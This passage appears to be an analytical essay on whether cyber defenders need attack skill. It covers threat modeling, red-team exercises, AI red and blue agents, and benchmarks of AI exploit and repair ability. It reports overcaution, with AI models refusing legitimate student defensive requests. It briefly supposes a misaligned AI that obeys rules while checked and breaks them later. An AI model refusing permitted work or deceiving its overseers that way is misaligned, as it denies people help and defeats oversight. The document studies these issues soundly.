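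The overlap gives a rough estimate of how much each vendor missed. Over five months of 2018, the second vendor's feed included 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first vendor's included 1.3% of the second's. If each feed were a random sample of all discoverable indicators, the second vendor would have had about 13% of the total and the first about 1.3%. A customer who paid for both would still have lacked about 86% of the total.

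Real feeds are not random samples. If each vendor mostly sees attacks on its own customers, the overlap will be low even when both cover those customers well, so the estimate may understate their coverage. Harmless addresses listed by mistake would have the same effect. But if both vendors tend to find the most conspicuous indicators, they may miss more than the estimate suggests.

Other measurements also show large gaps. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) examined a wide range of public and commercial feeds and found significant limitations in using them for their stated purposes. In *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a community that shared threat information during the covid-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to covid-19. Sharing was therefore most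 useful for the new kind of threat.

These figures concern indicators, and two vendors with no addresses in common may still agree about how attackers work. But the low overlap means that a claim to "comprehensive" threat intelligence is not credible if it covers indicators. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds, and found that they worried less about missing threats than about wasting their analysts' time. Banks and governments defend themselves with this partial knowledge. Unless they are all badly protected, good protection does not require a complete adversary model.

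### What the practices need and what they produce

Threat modeling mainly requires a map of the system. Some attack skill helps in answering the follow-up questions, though a checklist can replace part of that skill. A model of the adversary helps most when the likely attacker is someone unusual, such as a former husband.

Threat modeling produces more dangerous knowledge than it requires. A finished threat model contains weak-point knowledge, including risks the owner has decided to accept, which may go unfixed for years. In New York, the analysis also revealed which machines nobody was monitoring, a form of coverage knowledge. Stevens and colleagues left the details out of their paper so that attackers could not use them.

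Threat intelligence describes likely attackers and their methods, and comparing it with a system's defenses shows which attacks those defenses cover. Customers need to know what their own systems contain and how the parts connect to tell which reports matter. Producing the intelligence can take attack skill, because analysts have to take malicious programs apart to see how they work, but customers pay someone else to do that.

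A hospital would therefore gain little safety by hiding attackers' habits from its AI, since much of that information is public. It would do better to limit the AI's access to the finished threat model. Microsoft often had each small team model only the feature it was building, and a hospital could likewise have one AI model its pharmacy system and another its patient records, so that neither needed a map of the whole. But an intruder may get from one system to the other through a connection that neither AI examined. Microsoft also required a threat model of the whole product, and an AI that made one for the hospital would have most of the knowledge that the hospital had meant to divide between the two AIs.

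## Red teams and simulated adversaries

A threat model is a set of beliefs about a system, some of which may be wrong. The system's owner can test these beliefs by having a red team attack the real system. The team needs an attacker's understanding, but the defenders who act on its findings may not need it, so red teams are relevant to premise 2 as well as premise 1.

### How an exercise runs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an intruder could reach the system that handles its drug orders. A few managers agree on that goal with an outside team and give the team written permission, because the attack would otherwise be a crime. The rules might forbid touching any equipment attached to a patient and name someone who can stop the exercise at any hour. The managers don't tell most of the security staff about the exercise, because it partly tests whether they notice the attack.

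The team also has to decide whom to imitate. British regulators test important banks and insurers through a program called CBEST. Specialist firms supply intelligence about who might plausibly attack each institution, and the testers build their scenarios from it. The European Union's framework for testing banks, TIBER-EU, works similarly. According to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, the most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deception of staff or a malicious insider.

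The testers then go through the stages of a real intrusion. They gather public information, get a first foothold, widen their access and move toward the goal, but they stop short of doing damage and record what they did and when. If the defenders keep them out, the owner may give them a foothold and let them continue, which testers call an assumed breach. OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* describes an exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) divided into two phases. The team first tried to stay hidden and later tried to provoke a response. The second phase gives an idea of how conspicuous an intruder can be before anybody reacts.

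After the exercise, the testers and defenders can compare the red team's record of its steps with the alarm logs to see which steps set off an alarm, which left only a trace and which left nothing. The team's report recommends repairs. The Bank of England advises firms to check that each repair works and reduces their exposure, rather than just record it as done. A careful owner also has testers retry the same route.

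Owners often use other tests that answer narrower questions.

| Test | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A program compares software and settings with a list of known flaws | Which known flaws are present |
| Penetration test | Skilled testers look for flaws in an agreed system and try to use them | Which flaws an intruder could really use |
| Scripted replay | A program repeats steps that a known attacker took elsewhere | Whether the defenses catch those steps |
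| Red-team exercise | Skilled testers pursue a goal by any permitted route, usually without the staff's knowledge | Whether the organization would notice an intruder and stop him |

### What exercises find that design reviews miss

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two exercises it had run at the same time, with similar methods, against a government services organization and a water utility. Each had at least one security operations center, a team that watches for intrusions. The red team eventually took full control of both networks. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the government services organization learned of the compromise only when CISA told it afterwards. According to *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026), the utility isolated the first three compromised computers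 within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and the red team had to switch to an assumed breach, in which testers are given initial access.

Someone reviewing the two designs might not have predicted this difference, since both organizations had detection tools. At the government services organization, the tools produced thousands of false alarms, many rated more serious than the real ones. Staff looked at some alerts the red team had caused, but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the system involved or what it was for. They also had no written procedure for passing a problem to someone else, and tended to wait when they were unsure.

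WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, attributes the utility's better performance to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting its staff act quickly. By this account, the staff needed knowledge of their own system and some authority to act more than they needed attack skill. A comparison of two organizations can't rule out other explanations. The utility's advantage was also limited, because once the red team had a foothold, it found passwords stored as readable text and gained access to every employee's email.

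An earlier exercise suggests that a defense can work even when the defenders don't detect the attacker. CISA's red team tested a large organization with a mature security program. The organization never detected the team, even when the team was trying to be noticed, but a second login step still kept the team out of one sensitive business system.

In a long, unannounced exercise against a federal agency, CISA (2024) found that the agency's detection relied on a list of "known-bad" signs and had trouble catching alternative methods. A test that only replayed the listed attacks could have missed this weakness. The exercise revealed it because the testers could choose other methods.

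The CBEST results are less detailed but cover more organizations. In 13 tests in 2025, the Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, poorly tuned alarms and networks with too few internal barriers. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders, and some help desks did little to check callers' identities. A design review would probably miss the spreadsheets because they weren't part of the system's design. The same firms had on average rated their own threat intelligence above its target level, so by their own account they knew a lot about attackers, yet they had left simpler weaknesses unfixed.

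Many of these weaknesses would also turn up in a cheaper check, such as an administrator searching shared folders for passwords, which doesn't require knowing how to break in. The exercise also shows that several ordinary weaknesses together lead to something the owner cares about, and that may persuade managers who ignored the same weaknesses in a list. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. He exaggerates, but the dismissed alerts at the government services organization fit his description quite well.

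### Whether tested organizations suffer less harm

There is little direct evidence that red-team exercises reduce later harm. The Bank of England states that CBEST improves the resilience of the firms it tests, but gives no figures for later breaches. CISA's accounts of its exercises describe what the team found and what the owner should change, but they don't provide evidence about later harm either.

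A test reduces harm only if the owner repairs the flaws it finds and those repairs stop attacks that would otherwise have happened. Owners vary greatly in how much they repair. When Joyce's NSA testers returned after two years, they found the same flaws open. By contrast, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that departments fixed every critical weakness found in a recent British trial of AI tools on government code. Repairs plausibly prevent later attacks, but this is much harder to measure. The red team's second attempt on the HACMS aircraft failed, but mostly because the engineers had rebuilt much of the software by then.

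American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the British regulators as saying that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defenses, more than ten years after CBEST began. Repeated findings across the sector do not necessarily mean that CBEST achieves little, because they may come from different firms, or from a firm that fixed one weak password system while testers found another.

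Comparing tested firms with untested ones would be misleading without careful adjustment. Regulators choose the most important institutions, which probably attract more attacks. Organizations that ask CISA for a test are probably more careful than average. And if a test helps a firm notice more intrusions, the firm will report more of them, which could make its record look worse.

The number of tested firms is also small. Suppose that 5% of comparable firms have a serious breach each year and that testing halves this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 900 tested firms and 900 untested ones for a year. At CBEST's 2025 rate of 13 tests a year, collecting enough data would take more than 20 years, even if researchers followed each firm for three years after its test. Regulators could learn something sooner by testing firms in random order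 and measuring a narrower outcome, such as how quickly each firm detects a later, unannounced intrusion.

Tests can also do harm by leaving behind openings that criminals could find. In an exercise that CISA described in November 2024, the red team got in through a web shell, a small program that lets someone control a web server remotely. According to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the web shell was left over from another company's earlier security assessment.

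### What a failed attack shows

Critics often object, correctly, that red teams try only some of the possible attacks. A team that finds no successful attack may have missed one, so red teaming can never show that none remain.

Hiring more teams helps less when the teams share blind spots. Suppose a hospital has one open route, and each team has a 60% chance of finding it. If three teams work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If there is also a 10% chance that the route is of a kind no team thinks to try, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 16%, and adding more teams can't bring it below 10%. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between exercises, which should reduce shared blind spots, although testers trained in similar ways may still have some in common.

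Supporters of red teams can reply that the teams test assumptions that no proof covers. A correct proof about a login system does not protect a hospital whose help desk resets a password for any caller who sounds upset. Design reviews depend on similar assumptions, such as that the diagram is complete or that someone reads the alarms. A red team can show that one of these assumptions is false by getting in, even if the team did not know beforehand that the owner was relying on it.

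This reply justifies using both methods, but it doesn't remove the objection. A red team can test only the assumptions that it thinks of and is allowed to break. The HACMS red team could not attack the hardware, and a team at a hospital cannot shut down intensive care to see what happens. Owners should therefore direct testers to the assumptions behind any proof they have, and should not treat a clean test report as a proof.

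The reply also supports part of the case for premise 1. Someone with attack skill has to look for the false assumptions, because the people who made them are badly placed to notice them. But that person can be an outsider who leaves after six weeks, and the defenders can then act on the report even if they couldn't have written it themselves.

### Describing an adversary and simulating one

People say red teams "simulate" attackers, but the word also covers much simpler activities. An analyst who doesn't play chess well can still know which openings a champion prefers and that he gets impatient in long games, and she can predict every move if he repeats a game from last year. But to reliably predict his moves in positions nobody has seen before, she has to find moves about as good as his, which means she could also play about as well as he does.

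If a simulated adversary is as capable as the real one, its attacks will succeed against every defense the real adversary could get past, including new ones. Anyone who has the simulation and can carry out its attacks can get past those defenses too. An adversary model provides less. It might include the fact that a gang usually phones the help desk, but not a way to fool a help desk that always calls back.

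The argument applies only to simulations that produce attacks in working detail. A hospital may need to know only that an intruder would go for the backups first, and a rough simulation that predicted this would help with defense even if it couldn't break into anything. Finding a new attack doesn't always require understanding either. Some testing tools, with no understanding of a program, feed it millions of random inputs until it crashes, and a few of those crashes reveal flaws that an attacker could develop into an attack.

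A scripted replay performs only the recorded steps of an attack, so it may stop if the hospital has renamed a server or closed a connection. Running it takes no attack skill, though writing it may have taken a lot. A longer script can include alternatives to try when a step fails, but someone has to think of each one beforehand. A replay is therefore fairly safe to give to a defender and good for checking whether an alarm still works, but it won't discover an attack that its author didn't know about.

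Unlike the replay, a human red teamer looks for another route when one is closed, using whatever she has learned about this particular system. She is partly pretending to be a criminal, since she doesn't want the money and will stop when asked, but her skill is real and she still has it after the exercise. Owners manage the risk of misuse through contracts, background checks, the law and limits on how long she has access.

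An AI red agent that can find new attacks is more like a human red-teamer than a script, and current models can find them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking range, or practice network for testing attacks, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody had planted a flaw in this range, so the models had to find their own way in. Calling an attack a simulation doesn't change a model's ability to carry it out, even when the model is attacking its own containment to test it.

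AI red agents are also cheap enough to use far more often than people. In the British trial, nine government organizations used AI to examine their public code for a month. They spent £13,000 on the models and got 407 findings, about £32 each, excluding staff time. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reports that the best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a larger process. One team had separate agents investigate how individual findings could combine into an attack path. By dividing the work this way, an owner could limit what each agent sees, but the whole process would still produce plans for attacks.

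### Red and blue agents in Cyber Shield

The British government wants to make such agents part of the country's defenses. On 7 July 2026, the NCSC set out a plan for Cyber Shield, which it is developing with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, red agents would probe systems for weaknesses while blue agents defended them in real time, under the control of the systems' owners. The blue agents would scan continuously and help detect and respond to threats, according to teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered Cyber Shield initiative for UK cyber defence*.

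Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) lists six functions the plan requires: reliable and explainable agents, secure cooperation between agents with different owners, automated discovery and repair of flaws, sharing of insight across organizations, scanning of important British networks, and rapid national measures such as blocking malicious web domains. Some scanning of this kind already exists, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC has given no timeline for the plan.

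The agents are supposed to generate and share "insight", which leaves open what information a red agent would give a blue one. The tasks suggest that the blue agent would need to know which flaws the red agent found and what they led to, which is weak-point knowledge. If it also received a timed record of the attack, it could check its own logs and learn what its alarms had missed, which is coverage knowledge. The blue agent could in turn give the red agent information about how the system is built, what has changed and which alarms are active. This would make the red agent's tests more thorough and the red agent more dangerous, just as knowing a defense's secret check helped the automated attack that Nasr and colleagues ran.

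Whether the blue agent needs the red agent's skill depends on the task. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* divides the defensive uses of AI into hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

Hardening a system requires skill at attacking it, but the red agent can supply most of that skill. The blue agent could propose a change, have the red agent attack the changed system, and keep the change if the attack failed. By repeating this, it could compare defenses by the best attack found against each, without finding any attacks itself. The result would be only as good as the red agent, and a blue agent that did not understand the attacks might keep fixing them one at a time when a single design change would prevent them all.

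Detection depends largely on knowing what is normal, as it did at the water utility. Investigation is harder without attack skill, because an agent that finds one trace of an intruder has to guess where the intruder went next. Developers might supply part of that skill by training the agent on records of attacks. To respond, the agent mainly needs to know which machines it can disconnect without hurting anyone, and to have permission to disconnect them.

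A blue agent could therefore do much of its work with little attack skill, but it would still learn a lot about its own system, including unfixed flaws that the red agent had found. The hospital could limit this knowledge by having the red agent pass on only instructions, such as "close this connection", though the blue agent could still guess that the connection had mattered. A person or the red agent would then have to decide on any request to reopen it.

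If blue agents at different organizations shared only descriptions of attackers, the result would resemble ordinary threat intelligence, but the plan also includes national scanning and analysis of the combined data to understand the country's exposure. An agent with access to all of this information would know about weak points at many hospitals, even if each hospital's agents knew only about their own hospital.

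Some security professionals doubt that the plan addresses the main problem. Michael Jepson, who heads penetration testing at the firm CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that many break-ins come from failures of process or configuration, which an AI agent would not flag as technical flaws. The CBEST findings support his point about the causes, but an agent could be told to look for weak passwords. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to the findings. His concern seems better founded, because a red agent that finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them mainly accumulates dangerous knowledge.

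The red and blue agents may also be less separate than their names suggest. The NCSC wants to work with frontier AI developers, and it would be natural to run both agents on the same general-purpose model with different instructions and permissions. The blue agent would then have the red agent's attack skills whether or not it needed them, and the hospital could withhold from it only the red agent's findings and permission to attack.

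## Whether attack skill and defense skill come apart in AI models

A developer could keep the red agent's attack skill out of the blue agent by giving the hospital a separate model that defends well and attacks badly, if such a model is possible. (Training a capable model to refuse attacks is different, because the skill stays in the model.) Whether it is possible may depend on the task. The main tasks of defense are finding a flaw, proving it with an exploit, repairing it, detecting an intrusion and responding to one. Writing exploits is already attack work, so the question is whether a model can do the other four tasks well without being good at writing exploits.

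### Finding flaws without exploiting them

Showing that a flaw exists is usually much easier than exploiting it. Suppose a program for viewing X-rays crashes whenever someone opens a certain file. The crash shows that the program has a flaw, but it doesn't give an attacker control of the computer. To take control, the attacker has to arrange the program's memory so that the program runs his instructions instead of crashing, and he often has to get past several protections.

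In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could find software flaws but could rarely do the harder task of exploiting them. It reported 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all of them real. Researchers then had it try to write working exploits for the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs in web pages, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues recall that Anthropic described the model in March as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them".

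A month later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models on two further tests that outside researchers built.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
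| ExploitBench: full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: running forbidden code through the intended flaw, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |

ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model information about a flaw in advance, so they measure the ability to write exploits separately from the ability to find flaws. ExploitBench also provides the patch that fixed the flaw. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only the newer ones got any further. ExploitGym switches off some protections that real systems have, so its results may overstate what the models could do to a well-configured computer.

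Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws, but by a smaller factor. Anthropic ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused roughly two to four times as many crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on how one counts them. It also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 never did.

According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack. They attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and report that the same improvements made it much better at patching. This is plausible, since working out why a program crashes takes many of the same skills as writing an exploit. If they are right, the gap in Opus 4.6 between finding flaws and exploiting them was a stage in the development of general-purpose models. Finding flaws came first because it was easier,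 and exploiting them followed a few months later. Two models from one company can't show that this always happens, but they are a reason not to rely on the gap lasting.

### Whether the gap has closed

Tests on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, show a similar change. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 real thefts that happened after every model they tested was released, so the models could not have learned about them in training. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws behind these thefts. They then had five agents attempt each theft on a copy of the blockchain from just before it happened, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

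The test required more of an agent to exploit a flaw than to find one. For an exploit to succeed, the agent had to look up the contract's state, obtain the necessary tokens and finish with more money than it started with, all without hints. It got credit for finding a flaw if its report included the right one, and the scoring ignored false alarms. An agent could therefore have done well at finding flaws by listing many suspicions without understanding any of them in depth.

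Peng and colleagues ran their experiments in February and March 2026. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had turned flaws into simulated thefts for all 12 contracts in a different set of recent thefts, taking $35 million. Some of the improvement over the earlier results may come from the test, which allowed eight attempts at each contract. The second-best model took about $20 million from the same contracts.

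The newest results come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Its network had stronger defenses than the weakly protected one that Mythos Preview was the first to solve in April. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so these runs measured what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

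Zero Energy tests only attack, so it can't show how closely attack skill and defense skill are linked. It does show that if a hospital uses one of the strongest models to find flaws, that model will also be very good at attacking. The hospital could use a weaker model like Opus 4.6 instead, but that model would miss many of the flaws a stronger one would find, and criminals with access to the stronger model could find them first. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

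### Attacks that need no new exploit

A model that is poor at writing exploits can still be good at breaking into systems. Exploit benchmarks measure a difficult part of attack skill that many break-ins don't involve. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that most of these models used basic methods, such as passwords left exposed.

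Criminals who use AI also seem to rely on basic methods. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine cheap models with software originally written for red teams. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. AI mostly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

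Opus 4.6's record of two exploits in several hundred attempts is therefore less reassuring than it might seem. A hospital would still have reason to worry about a blue agent that couldn't write an exploit for Firefox but could read a shared folder full of passwords. Poor attack skill would make a model safe only if the model were also bad at simple methods like this. Such a model would struggle to defend well, since looking for exposed passwords is one of the most useful things a defender can do.

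### Repairing flaws that others have found

Repair is the task for which the case for separation looks strongest. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested eight agents on 40 real flaws in 25 systems. Companies had paid outsiders between $10 and $30,485 each for reporting them. In one system, called Lunary, any user could delete another user's project because the program never checked who owned it. The agents faced three tasks for each flaw:

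- Detect: find a flaw without being told about it, and write an exploit that proves it.
- Exploit: write an exploit for a flaw described in a report.
- Patch: repair a flaw after receiving its details. In Lunary, adding one condition to a single line was enough.

Three of the agents came with tools made for editing code. The other five could only type commands into a terminal.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
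|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with coding tools | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| o3-high with coding tools | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o4-mini with coding tools | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, terminal only | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| o3-high, terminal only | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1, terminal only | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, terminal only | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, terminal only | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

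The o4-mini agent repaired 90% of the flaws but could exploit only about a third of them. The scores for o3-high suggest that much of this gap comes from the coding tools. With the tools, o3-high repaired 90% of the flaws, compared with 35% without them, while its exploit score changed by only 10 points. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the gap to the tools. The two agents built on OpenAI's coding tool refused to cooperate 14.1% and 11.2% of the time, which may also have lowered their exploit scores.

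Among the five agents that had only a terminal, those that were better at exploiting also tended to be better at repairing. The correlation is about 0.8, although five agents are too few to establish much. Across all eight agents it is only about 0.1, because coding tools greatly raised the repair scores of the other three. A hospital could therefore give its agent good tools for repair and none for attack. This would improve the agent's defense without improving its attack skill, but the agent could become a better attacker if it ever obtained other tools.

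The scores also show how far information can replace skill. The Detect and Exploit tasks both required a working exploit, and the main difference was that agents in the Exploit task got a report describing the flaw. Agents scored at most 12.5% without the report and at least 32.5% with it. Even a hint that named only the general category of weakness raised the total bounty value of the flaws that the agents found from $9,700 to $18,705. Peng and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier test on smart contracts, in which hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

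Weak attack skill is therefore a less useful precaution in repair work. An agent that only repairs flaws doesn't need to find them, but it needs a description of each one, and even the models of 2025 could often write an exploit from such a description. The hospital would do better to give the agent one report at a time and take away its access to the live system while it works.

### Whether a repair needs a demonstration

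BountyBench counted a repair as successful if the program still passed its usual tests and a prepared exploit no longer worked. The agent that wrote the repair didn't have to write the exploit, but the researchers had to prepare one. A bad repair could still pass if it blocked that exploit but left another way to use the same flaw.

Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge built autonomous systems to find and repair flaws planted in open-source software. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) cites the contest as a demonstration of automated patching. In the 2024 semifinal, a system could submit a repair only after submitting an input that triggered the flaw. The 2025 final dropped this requirement, though the organizers still judged repairs by running inputs known to trigger the flaws. The finalists together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them.

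Writing a repair therefore doesn't require the ability to demonstrate the flaw, but checking the repair usually does. Demonstrating a flaw is much easier than building an attack, because an input that crashes the program is enough. A model with the abilities of Opus 4.6 could supply many such inputs. When a standard repair removes a whole class of flaws, as a rewrite in a memory-safe language does, nobody needs to demonstrate each flaw.

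AI already seems to be speeding up the repair of software flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October, though many flaws that AI has reported elsewhere remain unfixed.

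### Attack and defense in the same match

BountyBench tested repair on copies of programs that nobody was using. In October 2025, Balassone and colleagues published results from 23 contests in which some AI agents defended running computers while others attacked them. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

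The defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. The difference is statistically significant, but the two jobs were not equally hard, because each defender started with full administrator access to its machine and each attacker started with only a network address.

The match records also show that in 17 of the 25 cases where a team's defender patched a flaw, the team's attacker failed to break into the opponent's identical machine. The same model did both jobs, so a difference in attack skill between models doesn't explain these failures. The defender could look at the machine from the inside, and in some matches the opponent may have closed the hole before the attacker reached it. In BountyBench, access to information also made a large difference to what a model could do.

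The defenders' advantage disappeared once they also had to keep their machines running. Only 23.9% patched a flaw and kept every service available throughout. 15.2% did this and also had no intruder, and some of those were lucky that their attacker never found a way in. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but with so few matches, this is weak evidence that attack and defense were equally difficult. For the 23.9% figure, the true difference could plausibly range from about 14 points in the defenders' favor to 22 points in the attackers' favor.

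Defenders often lost points by changing things unrelated to any flaw, such as the settings for remote login. In one match, both defenders patched a flaw, but one machine earned none of the 200 points for staying available and the other earned 50. People also had to redirect some agents. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be more careful. But the contest suggests that defenders need to know which parts of a system to leave unchanged, a skill that isn't tested by writing exploits or patches.

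### Defense without a clear signal of success

In a September 2026 NCSC post that begins with Flake's maxim about technical and political problems, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a general explanation for this problem. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin sets out his two main reasons.

An attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked, because the exploit runs or the malicious program connects back from inside the network. Automated systems do well with signals like these because they can keep trying until one appears. Defenders often have no such signal. If a hospital's agent blocks a suspicious connection and the alerts stop, the agent may have shut out an intruder, the intruder may have found another route, or there may never have been an intruder.

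Defenders also act on the systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch can cut off everyone who works remotely, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. An agent that makes 100 changes a day and gets each one right 99% of the time will make at least one mistake on about 63% of days, if its mistakes are independent. Chismon thinks a person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. He notes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's computers and a defensive mistake that does the same, except that they can't reprimand the attacker.

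The argument applies better to some tasks than to others. Finding and repairing flaws in source code can give a fairly clear signal, since a crash shows that a flaw is real and the usual tests show whether a patch breaks anything. Defenders can also practice on a replica, such as the digital twins in UPGRADE, where mistakes harm nobody. Attackers don't always get clear signals, and they can't always retry after a failure. Chismon himself lists avoiding detection among an attacker's problems, and an intruder who sees no response may not know whether the defenders are watching. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so it has to be reliable.

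Detection and response on a live network fit his argument best, but they are also the tasks with the least evidence about AI. BountyBench did not test them, and the 2025 contest did not measure whether a defender noticed an intruder. If Chismon is right, the evidence is scarce partly because success at these tasks is hard to score. That difficulty would also make the skills harder to train, because developers improve models most easily on tasks that a program can grade. Models might then become excellent at attack well before they become dependable at response, which would separate the two kinds of skill in the opposite direction from the one the hospital wants.

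### Knowing what not to break

Chismon's argument also implies that defenders need knowledge that attackers can do without. The NCSC suggests judging whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An agent can disconnect an office laptop at once, since the effect is small and easy to undo. Before it disconnects the server that handles drug orders, it needs information on which wards depend on that server, whether they can work on paper for an hour and who has the authority to decide. A criminal who encrypts every machine he can reach doesn't need this information, though it would help him if he wanted to do as much harm as possible.

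Some of this is part of the system map, and the rest is about what the hospital values and what its managers will tolerate. None of it involves writing exploits. So a model that is poor at attack could plausibly be good at deciding how to respond to an intrusion, as long as it got the intruder's location from another source. Detection is similar, except for tracing where an intruder went next.

Researchers could test whether attack skill and defense skill can be separated by building a replica of a hospital's network, running the same automated intruder against it each time, and assigning the defense to models with widely different exploit scores. If the low-scoring models detected as many intrusions and disrupted as few services as the high-scoring ones, a hospital could assign detection and response to a model that is bad at attacking. The models would need similar general ability, because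 a model that is worse at exploits is usually worse at most other things too. For the same reason, the hospital would probably have to accept a less capable defender unless a developer found a way to remove attack skill without weakening the model's other skills.

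## AI defenders restricted from attacking

Premise 2, that whoever defends a system must have an attacker's understanding of it, would be false if an AI could defend a hospital well without having that understanding itself. Developers already restrict defensive AI in several ways, but only some of these restrictions limit what the AI knows. Leaving texts about hacking out of a model's training data keeps it from learning from them, and withholding the hospital's list of open flaws denies it that information. Training the model to refuse requests for exploits, or blocking its answers, only restricts how it uses what it knows.

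The difference matters less when the worry is a criminal customer, since any of these restrictions can keep an exploit from him. A misaligned AI is harder to deal with because it could obey a rule while people were checking and break it later, though it couldn't use knowledge it didn't have. A model that defends well but refuses to attack may still know how to attack, so it is not a counterexample to premise 2.

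### Refusals in a student competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional red teams. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how three AI models from 2024 responded to 2,390 requests for help drawn from the competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes answers too vague to use. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%.

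The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, the highest rate for any task. They refused 34.3% of requests about analyzing malicious software and none about reading logs. Hardening means closing unneeded ways into a system and tightening its settings. A technician can do much of this work without attack skill, so the refusals were a poor guide to which requests would have helped an attacker.

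The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted the requests by keyword instead of writing matched pairs, so the requests with those words may also have been more sensitive in other ways. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such words and that these account for roughly one in eight refusals, so most refusals must have had another cause. The researchers found that a program could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical summary of a request's meaning, but hardly better than chance from the suspicious words and claims of authorization alone. They think the models had learned to avoid anything that resembled a harmful request.

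Students who said their work was authorized, by mentioning that they were on the blue team or in a sanctioned contest, got refusals 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out such claims, the refusal rate for these tasks fell to 13.7%, although some of the requests might have succeeded on a second try without any change. The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both a claim of authorization and a suspicious word, but judging by the published figures, there were only about ten of these. Claims of authorization probably led to more refusals because people who want help with an attack also make them, and a model can't check whether they are true.

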